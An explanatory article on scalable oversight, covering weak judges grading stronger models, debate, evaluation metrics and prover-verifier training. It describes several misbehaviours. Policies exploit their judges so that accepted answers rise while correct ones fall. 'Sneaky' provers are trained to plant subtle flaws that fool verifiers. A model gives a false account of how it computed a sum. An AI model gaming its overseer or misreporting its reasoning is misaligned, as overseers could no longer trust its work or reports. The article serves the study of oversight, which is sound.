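# Experiments with small learned judges and verifiers overseeing stronger models

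## Small judges, strong models and how the gap is measured

In research on AI oversight, a judge is the model or person that decides whether an answer is right, or which of several answers is right. In many experiments the judge is weaker than the model it assesses. It may be a smaller language model, or a person with little time or little knowledge of the subject. These experiments are part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. Researchers want to know whether a weaker judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones, what help it needs, and whether its verdicts stay reliable once the stronger model trains on them.

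### Why anyone wants a weak judge

Much of the demand comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several answers to a question. Each answer gets a grade, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high grades become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers in one run. The tasks were mathematics, code and logic, so simple programs graded the answers without a judge, by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests.

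Where no program can check the work, someone has to read it. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used human reviewers to judge agents that operate a computer. Three annotators labelled each recorded session as a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The 1,019 final verdicts took roughly 800 hours of human work, or about 47 minutes each. At that rate, 5.3 million verdicts would take more than four million hours. The comparison is rough, because a maths answer is quicker to read than a hundred-step computer session, but even a tenth of that time would be infeasible.

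Large models cost far less than people but are still not cheap. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge in the same study, cost about $100 for one pass over the 1,019 sessions. At that rate, 5.3 million verdicts would cost about half a million dollars for each training run.

Small judges use much less computing. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges in otherwise identical training runs. One had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and wrote out its judgments. The other had 1.7 billion parameters and used a probe, a light classifier that outputs a score directly. The small judge used 2.33 hours of computing against 24.98, and the model trained with it scored higher on a science benchmark, 0.643 against 0.594. Part of the time saved presumably comes from skipping the written judgment, not from the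 smaller size. GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the final trained models, so the higher score may partly reflect the probe having learned to score as GPT-4o does.

The second reason for studying weak judges is that if AI systems become more capable than the people who oversee them, every available overseer will be weaker than the system it oversees. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a nearer-term version, in which a developer may use last year's model to grade this year's. The two reasons call for different remedies. A team that chose a small judge to save money can send the hard cases to a better one, but a team whose best judge is already weaker than the policy has no better judge to send them to.

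### Judges, verifiers, debates and consultancies

A verifier is a judge, usually a small trained model, that scores how likely a single solution is to be correct. Some experiments train a stronger model, the prover, to write solutions that the verifier can check. A reward model is a trained model whose score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a verifier becomes a reward model when someone trains a policy on its scores.

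Other experiments give the judge help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two models each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the winner. They illustrated the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a single move by an expert program is good. But a second copy of the program can play the best reply, the first can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score. Irving and colleagues hoped that arguments in ordinary language would work the same way, on the central assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

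Later researchers often use a simpler form of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses proposer–critic debates, in which one model writes and defends a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge rules on the solution.

Consultancy is the one-sided comparison, in which a single model argues for an answer with no opponent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer, which is closer to how people use these models.

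Debates require more computation than single verdicts because several model calls precede each ruling. Irving and colleagues recognized the problem at the outset, under the heading "Human time is expensive", and suggested training models to predict the human's verdict. They assumed, but did not show, that the predictors need not be as smart as the debaters, reasoning that judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

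### Why the experiments use questions with known answers

Researchers mostly run these experiments on school mathematics, programming problems with test suites, or reading questions with an answer key, because they need the right answers to measure how often the judge is wrong. Outside an experiment, anyone who had those answers would not need a judge and, as Kenton and colleagues (2026) remark, would simply train on them. The experimenters therefore withhold the answer key, or ground truth, from the judge and, in the main runs, from the training algorithm too. They use it only to score the judge and the policy afterwards, in place of the panel of experts that a more realistic study would need. Elasky and colleagues similarly describe code and logic puzzles as testbeds on the way to tasks such as planning research.

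Answer keys make the measurement more precise but limit it to fewer kinds of task. A critic can show that a step in algebra is false, but a weak research plan may have no single sentence that can be shown to be wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect in domains like research planning. An answer key also covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct. The keys also have errors. Elasky and colleagues found mismatches between task descriptions and tests in one coding benchmark when they read what the debaters had said about it.

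### Ways in which a judge can be weaker

Size, in parameters or computing power, can be a misleading measure of a judge's weakness. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) paired a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge from a newer model family. The judge had 0.39 times the policy's parameters, yet it solved 58.5% of 200 held-out maths problems and the policy solved 61%, a difference well within sampling error.

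Unaided accuracy, the share of tasks a model solves alone, is therefore a second measure of the gap, and it tracks size only loosely. On the programming problems of Elasky and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 120 and 20 billion parameters solved 67.7% and 59.0%, a difference of 8.7 percentage points. Two Qwen models with 122 and 35 billion parameters solved 73.7% and 65.2%, a difference of 8.5 points, even though the larger Qwen model is about three and a half times the size of the smaller one and the larger gpt-oss model is six times the size of its counterpart. On a set of abstract grid puzzles, the difference was 50 points, with Gemini 3.1 Pro solving 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solving 12.5%.

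The gap can also change during an experiment. In Kenton and colleagues (2026), the judge was a smaller and less capable model than the policy, but it solved about 66% of the maths problems, slightly more than the policy did at the start of training. The policy overtook the judge during training.

Limiting a judge's reasoning time also handicaps it, without changing its size. In a variant of the same experiment, the researchers switched off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then probably no longer work the problems out for itself.

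The gap between judge and debaters can also be one of information. When OpenAI presented the debate proposal in 2018, language models were too weak for real arguments, so the researchers gave the debaters more knowledge than the judge instead of more ability. The debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, and the judge saw six pixels. In reading experiments, the debaters likewise have the article, and the judge gets only the passages they quote. Kenton and colleagues (2024) separate this information gap from gaps in skill. The distinction matters because a judge who lacks the article needs somebody to supply the right quotation, while more quotations may not help a judge who can see everything but cannot follow it.

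Expertise matters mainly for human judges, whose strength also depends on how much time they have. A specialist with five minutes and a novice with an afternoon are both weak judges, but for different reasons, so the same assistance may not suit both.

All of these describe how well the judge could do the task, but judging is a separate skill. The debater models of Elasky and colleagues solved 60–74% of the problems alone, but were right 76–91% of the time when they only had to check an answer. A model that is good at the task can also be a poor judge. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on students' faulty programs and then assessed one another's feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote excellent feedback, but as a judge it missed nearly half of the invalid items and rejected more of the valid ones than any other model. Training can also matter more than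 size. A 9-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained as a judge reached 86.3% balanced accuracy (explained below), compared with 77.0% for a 235-billion-parameter model without that training.

Wang compares the policy's skill at solving with the judge's skill at judging. The measure of judging skill is the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge.

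### The measures

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can accept a correct answer (a true positive, TP), accept a wrong one (a false positive, FP), reject a wrong one (a true negative, TN) or reject a correct one (a false negative, FN). All the measures of the judge described below are calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, (TP + TN) divided by all verdicts. Uplift is the judge's accuracy with some procedure minus its accuracy under a stated baseline. In the digit experiment, the judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in turn by an honest and a dishonest debater, an uplift of 29.5 percentage points. An uplift figure is hard to interpret without its baseline, because debate tends to show more uplift over consultancy than over the judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues (2024)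 call consultancy a weak baseline because their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, FP / (FP + TN). It is arguably the most important number for training. A false negative only withholds a deserved reward, as Elasky and colleagues point out, while a false positive rewards flawed reasoning. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is J on a more familiar scale, (J + 1) / 2.

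Macro-F1 takes a little more work. The F1 score for correct answers is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It is high only if the judge finds most of the correct answers and seldom accepts wrong ones. The F1 score for wrong answers is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN), and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how strongly the verdicts correlate with the truth, from −1 through 0 to 1:

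MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Performance gap recovered measures the policy, not the judge. It is the policy's improvement over a baseline as a share of the largest improvement that seemed possible. In Kenton and colleagues (2026), a policy trained with a lone judge peaked at 72.6% accuracy, one trained with debate at 74.7%, and one trained directly on the answer key at 77.3%. Debate thus recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the lone judge and the answer key, or 45%. That percentage makes a two-point gain sound larger than it is, and because the denominator is so small, a modest error in any of the three peaks would change the result considerably.

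### The judge that accepts everything

A judge that accepts every answer has the same accuracy as the policy it judges. If the policy improves from 60% to 90% correct, the judge's accuracy also rises from 60% to 90%, even though the judge has not changed and still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

The table sets it beside a judge that does discriminate, accepting 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

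| Measure | Accepts everything, policy 60% right | Accepts everything, policy 90% right | Discriminates, policy 60% right | Discriminates, policy 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MCC | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

With 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, the judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 180/190, or 0.95, for correct answers and 0 for wrong answers. The average is 0.47. Its MCC is undefined because the formula gives zero divided by zero, but researchers set it to zero by convention.

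Once the policy is good enough, the useless judge has higher accuracy than the useful one. Raw accuracy can therefore rise throughout a training run while oversight fails completely. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 partly because a consultant's arguments push judges towards agreement, and accuracy favours a judge that leans towards the more common verdict.

Macro-F1 and MCC are better, but the table shows that they drift too. The discriminating judge's MCC falls from 0.59 to 0.41 because wrong answers have become rarer, even though the judge is equally good in both columns. This can mislead researchers who treat a falling MCC as the sign that a policy is exploiting its judge, as Kenton and colleagues (2026) do. The effect is slight in their case, since for a judge like the one in the table, a policy whose accuracy moves from 65% to 75% would shift the MCC by only about 0.04. *Balanced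 Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy because it does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. It describes two judges that screened 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a policy. The judge with the higher accuracy (90%) caught 57% of the violations, while the one with 85% accuracy caught 76%.

Real judges come close to accepting everything. The 14 judges tested by Jain and colleagues typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback and caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. On the hardest sessions in Sun and colleagues, one 30-billion-parameter judge caught 1.5% of the failures. A judge that rejected all of those sessions would have matched the best model's raw accuracy,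 because about 70% of them were failures.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for recovering a policy's true accuracy from a biased judge's acceptance rate. The formula subtracts the judge's false positive rate from its acceptance rate, then divides by J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For example, a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% will accept 60% of answers from a policy that is right half the time, and (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 gives the correct 0.5. No later correction can recover the accuracy if the judge accepts every answer, because J is then zero and the formula would require dividing by it.

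Training also stops when J is zero. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing if all of them receive the same reward. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the general case. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)², where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and noise that doesn't change the sign of J affects only the speed. In experiments on programming tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, the outcome also switched at J = 0.

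The reassuring half of that result depends on J staying constant, but a policy in training tends to find the wrong answers that its judge accepts. One of Wang's judges, a 3-billion-parameter model grading a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, began with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 27%. Late in training its false positive rate was 86%, so J had fallen from 0.53 to at most 0.14. Over the same run, the share of the policy's held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%, a drop that a developer without an answer key would not see.

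## Checkability and how prover-verifier training works

Prover-verifier training uses a policy's tendency to exploit its judge to improve the judge. The prover learns to write both correct solutions that convince a small verifier and wrong solutions that fool it, and the verifier then trains on both. If training works, the verifier becomes harder to fool and the prover's correct solutions become easier to check. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) devised the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* and ran it on toy problems with small neural networks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted it in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* to train language models on school mathematics.

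### Completeness and soundness

Suppose a prover π answers a problem x with a written solution π(x) that ends in a final answer. The solution counts as correct if that answer matches the answer key. The verifier gives the solution a score v between 0 and 1. Kirchner and colleagues call the prover checkable by this verifier if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
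- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same model family as π, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Completeness and soundness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that accepts everything is complete if the prover is always right, and one that rejects everything is perfectly sound.

Soundness covers only adversaries that have the same size and architecture as the helpful prover and are trained in the same way. Kirchner and colleagues chose this limit because they were asking whether one system can rely on another of a known kind. For that, the verifier only needs to avoid being fooled by the kind of model whose answers people will use.

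For some tasks, random checks guarantee a minimum chance of catching an error. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for clashes. If the schedule has J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a clash fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however capable the system that wrote it. With ten requirements, 20 such checks would miss a clash at most about 12% of the time. A learned verifier has no such guarantee, so its soundness has to be tested by trying to fool it, and the strength of the evidence depends on how good those attempts are.

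Kirchner and colleagues do not expect a neural network to meet either condition exactly. In practice they look for a helpful prover that is usually right, and a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions but few of the wrong solutions from adversaries with a limited training budget. These wrong solutions are harder to reject than a policy's ordinary mistakes, because the adversaries were trained to get them accepted.

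*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) includes a tolerance for verifier error in its definition of an interactive proof. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − c when the honest prover argues for it. It may accept a false claim with probability at most s, regardless of the prover, where c + s < 1. This amounts to requiring a positive Youden's J even on the hardest claims and against the most deceptive prover.

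In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that the 2024 definition of completeness requires a prover to be correct as well as checkable. Under it, a prover that gets one problem wrong is not checkable, however clear its other solutions are. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. This lets them divide the work between two models. They train a solver only for correct answers, and a "translator" rewrites the solver's working in a checkable form while keeping its answer.

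### Legibility, explanation and correctness

A legible solution lets the reader tell whether it is correct. An explanation, as Kirchner and colleagues use the word, describes how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes an example of a solution that is legible but doesn't explain the model's answer. Researchers traced the computation inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found that one path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A reader can use that description to check the sum, but it is a false account of what the network did.

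The traced circuit explains the answer but is not legible. Understanding such a circuit takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words, so it is impractical for checking an addition. The written sum gives a reader grounds for accepting a claim without seeing the model's internal state. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency."

A solution can also be correct without being legible. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate this with compressed sorting code that works but is hard to check by reading. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) found that the reasoning models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning before giving a coherent final response. How often this happens seems to depend on the set-up. The research note *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the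 R1 experiment through a different hosting provider and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with Jose's 4.30.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether correct reasoning helps a weaker model that reads it. They took only problems that 12 open models had all solved, gave the models' unfinished reasoning to much weaker models, and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 at 81%, ranked 11th in how much its reasoning helped. Accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39, with exceptions such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness.

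A sample solution from Kim and Lee is legible but incorrect. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. Their untrained solver multiplies 42 by 3 and gives 126 as the total, but the answer is 168. The solution is easy to check because anyone can see that it doesn't add yesterday's 42 books. Under the 2024 definition, it counts against the prover's completeness, even though a verifier that scores it 0 is correct.

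Other researchers use "legible" differently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning as legible if a person can follow it, so even confused or mistaken reasoning can get the top score. A well-written but deceptive argument would be legible by that definition, whereas prover-verifier work counts it as illegible if it fools the reader.

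### The game

Anil and colleagues work with yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the question and sends the verifier one message. The verifier sees both and outputs a probability for each answer. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the true answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", regardless of the true answer, so their interests coincide when the true answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

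One of their tasks uses images of 10 by 10 red and blue pixels, each containing a single plus sign. The prover always argues that the plus is blue, even when it is red. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so it needs advice on where to look. After training, the prover sends the position of the blue plus if there is one. Otherwise, it sends the position of the most convincing patch it can find. The verifier looks there and answers no, so the message is useful even though the verifier has no reason to trust it.

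A verifier could reach high accuracy during training without checking anything, by learning to spot a "tell" in the prover's messages, an incidental feature that differs between the yes cases and the no cases. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. The verifier from the game still rejected all or nearly all false claims, while a verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover accepted them all.

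### Why the verifier has to move first

The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) fixes its strategy, anticipating that the other (the follower) will then make its best response. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, neither player can do better.

Anil and colleagues use a small example to show how training can fail when the prover commits to a strategy first. The input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true answer is yes when x is 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either send x itself or always send the uninformative message 2. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover commits to sending x, the verifier learns to read the answer off the message and gives "yes" a probability of 0 whenever x is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite in those cases.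 If the prover commits to sending 2, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is 1. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of burying the truth in noise.

Now suppose the verifier moves first and commits to answering yes only to the message 1. The prover gets a yes half the time if it is honest and never if it sends 2, so honesty becomes its best response. (Under the exact formula, the prover's loss is infinite with either strategy, because the verifier sometimes gives "yes" a probability of 0. Anil and colleagues add slight smoothing in training, which makes both losses finite and the loss from honesty lower.) Once the verifier has committed, noise no longer pushes it back to guessing, and the prover can gain only by meeting the verifier's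 standard of proof.

The verifier must also commit to a strategy before it sees the question. Otherwise it can always answer "yes" or always answer "no", whichever is right for that question, without learning a rule that would work on another. If the prover and verifier move simultaneously, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is the case where the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, since neither gains by changing alone. Anil and colleagues compared eight orders of play. Reaching an equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol only in the two orders where the verifier commits first, before the question appears. They assume throughout that such a protocol is available to the verifier.

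Hammond and Adam-Day prove that this match breaks once the verifier may randomise its answers and make some errors on false claims. In their counterexample, a valid protocol exists, but one input can be so common that a verifier minimising its average loss does better by accepting almost everything. Trained verifiers also minimise an average loss, so a low loss does not rule out failure on rare cases.

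### Theorem 1 and what it assumes

Kirchner and colleagues extend the game from yes-or-no questions to problems with many possible answers. A single prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions, and in the sneaky role wrong ones. Let q be 1 if a solution fits the role and 0 if it does not. The verifier minimises its classification loss over an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions. The prover receives a reward r(v, q) that must satisfy two conditions:

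- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more.

By Theorem 1, a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness if the family of provers contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions.

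The harder half of the proof works by finding changes that would raise a player's reward. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium but soundness fails, so some wrong solution scores above 0. The sneaky prover could then raise its reward by writing that solution, which contradicts the equilibrium. Likewise, if the helpful prover gets a problem wrong, it could raise its reward by writing a correct solution.

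The argument needs a verifier that makes no errors at equilibrium, which Kirchner and colleagues assume without giving a reason. Kim and Lee, who prove a similar theorem for their own game, explain that a verifier with zero loss exists, "namely, a perfect classifier". The theorem therefore assumes that the available verifiers include one that can grade every solution correctly. It does not show whether a small model can come close to this, which has to be tested by experiment.

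Real language models also break other assumptions of the theorem. They sample their outputs at random, and any one family of models can produce only some of the possible mappings from problems to solutions. Because the theorem's family includes every possible mapping, soundness is far more demanding than in the definition, since the verifier must reject every wrong solution that could exist. Nor is training neural networks guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge these gaps between the theory and their experiments and settle for an approximate, local equilibrium. The theorem is better read as a reason for the order of training than as a guarantee of its result.

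### The training algorithm

The method needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues took a standard set of grade-school word problems, added 100,000 more made with ChatGPT, and split them randomly in half. The verifier trains on one half and the prover on the other. Without the split, a verifier that had memorised the answers to the prover's problems might appear better at judging solutions than it is.

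Both models come from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier is usually far smaller than the prover. Training runs in rounds, each with a verifier phase followed by a prover phase. Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round. Only the set of solutions the verifier trains on changes between rounds.

In round 0, the verifier trains on solutions from the untrained prover. In later rounds, solutions from each earlier round's prover replace some of these, in equal shares, and the number of solutions per problem stays the same. Each source contributes equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The round 4 verifier has therefore had no more training than the round 0 verifier, so if it is harder to fool, that is because it trained on different solutions.

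The verifier learns from comparisons. Its raw score V can be any number, and under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired contests, the probability that solution a beats solution b is σ(V(a) − V(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). For a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the loss is

−log σ(V(correct) − V(wrong)) + a small penalty proportional to V²

The published formula lacks the minus sign. If the correct solution scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the first term is 0.13; if the scores are swapped, it is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score for a problem would leave the comparisons unchanged, so the penalty keeps the scores centred on zero. Kirchner and colleagues found that an ordinary classification loss, which treats each solution separately, led to much the same dynamics.

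In the prover phase, the verifier stays fixed. One language model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, with a different prompt for each. Both prompts contain instructions to write a detailed solution that explains every step. The sneaky prompt adds a paragraph introducing a "dishonest mode", with instructions to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out. For each problem, the algorithm picks a role at random and samples a batch of solutions, which the verifier scores. It then updates the prover with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and applies a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Because the two roles share one set of weights, training the sneaky prover also changes the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why the helpful prover's accuracy falls towards the end of a round.

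In the main run, the prover phase stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones. By then the sneaky prover has found an exploit, and its solutions go into the verifier's training set for the next round. Some other runs instead fixed the length of the prover phase at 4,000 or 8,000 steps.

This schedule only approximates the verifier-first game. The verifier commits before the prover responds, and the prover has thousands of steps to find a good response. But in the actual game the verifier would choose its rule by anticipating future attacks, while here it trains only on attacks that have already happened.

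### Three rewards for the prover

The reward that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues is signed relative convincingness. For each batch of solutions to one problem in one role, subtract the average verifier score from every score to get a relative score V′. The reward is then

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role;
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the solution does not fit the role;
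- −1, if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the solution fits.

Under the correctness-gated reward, a solution that fits its role earns its raw verifier score V, and any other solution earns a constant that should lie below practically all verifier scores (−2 in the experiments). The remaining variant, "iterative goodharting", has no roles and rewards the prover with V whether or not the solution is correct. It is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This variant resembles ordinary training against a reward model, except that the verifier is retrained between rounds on the exploits.

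Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions with verifier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the ones scoring 2 and 0 are correct. The average score is 0.5.

| Solution | Verifier score V | Relative score V′ | Signed relative convincingness | Correctness-gated | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
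| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The correctness-gated rewards are thus 2, −2, 0 and −2, and the signed relative ones are 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. They differ mainly in how they treat the correct solution with a score of 0. Signed relative convincingness penalizes it as heavily as the unconvincing wrong solution and more heavily than the more convincing wrong one, while the correctness-gated reward ranks it above both.

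Reinforcement learning makes a solution more likely when its reward exceeds the expected reward. If the expected reward is the average of the four rewards, it is −0.25 under signed relative convincingness and −0.5 under the correctness-gated reward. The correct but unconvincing solution then becomes less likely under signed relative convincingness and more likely under the correctness-gated reward.

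Signed relative convincingness therefore breaks the theorem's condition that solutions that fit their role must always earn more than those that don't. Kirchner and colleagues accept this deliberately to put convincingness ahead of correctness. In the sneaky role, the same four solutions would earn −1.5, 0.5, −1 and −1. A wrong solution earns a positive reward in this role only if it convinces the verifier more than the average solution in the batch does.

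Under the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover learned quickly to give wrong solutions but only slowly to make them convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the helpful and sneaky roles then drift into different writing styles. Because helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong, a verifier can score well in training by recognising the style, the "tell" that worried Anil and colleagues. To test this explanation, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to distinguish helpful from sneaky solutions. With signed relative convincingness, its AUC was close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5, the level of guessing, throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, the two roles remained easy to tell apart.

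Kim and Lee changed the signed relative reward so that a solution that does not fit its role always receives the penalty, however convincing it is. In their game, the faithful translator's role is to keep the solver's answer. If the solver was right, the convincing correct solution in the table would earn a positive reward and the other three would each receive −2. A convincing wrong solution can therefore no longer do better than an unconvincing correct one, but correct solutions with below-average scores still receive the full penalty.

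### The answer key trains both players

Unlike the main debate runs of Kenton and colleagues (2026), prover-verifier training uses the answer key throughout. The key is used to label the solutions the verifier compares, to balance the verifier's training set, and to check whether a prover's solution fits its role, which determines the sign or size of the reward. In iterative goodharting, the prover's reward doesn't depend on the key, but the verifier is still trained with it, and each round ends when the prover's accuracy falls below 20%. Kim and Lee also show the sneaky translator the correct answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

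The verifier is therefore no substitute for the key during training. Its contribution is pressure on how the prover writes.

The answer key also limits what the verifier can learn. A solution with a faulty step but the right final answer is labeled correct in the verifier's training data, and the helpful prover is rewarded for it if the verifier scores it highly. Soundness in this setting means rejecting wrong answers, which is a weaker requirement than rejecting bad arguments.

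Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without an answer key. They trained on a single dataset and did not test this. They expect their set-up to be less relevant where any ground truth is too hard or expensive to collect, and suggest that a verifier in those cases might have to rely on signals such as the consistency of a model's answers.

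## What prover-verifier training found about verifier size and human readers

Kirchner and colleagues used GPT-4-family models and grade-school word problems to study how weak the verifier can be, and whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. In one problem that recurs in their samples, Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45.

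### Training for correct answers alone

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It got much better at solving the problems, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. At about 8,000 steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

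To measure the effect on readers, the researchers hired 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge each solution. The contractors could not use paper, a calculator or the internet, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from every prover, so a contractor who accepted everything would have scored 50%. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

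Forty-five seconds is very little time. One sample task, about the combined weight of a frog, a snake and some other animals, has roughly 250 words and a long chain of sums. A contractor would have to read more than 300 words a minute just to reach the end.

The contractors could reliably tell correct from wrong solutions when these came from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the correctness-trained prover. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was largest on problems that the prover could not reliably solve, where a reader's check is most useful.

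This baseline is somewhat extreme. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped training it earlier, when it was less accurate but more legible, and say they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

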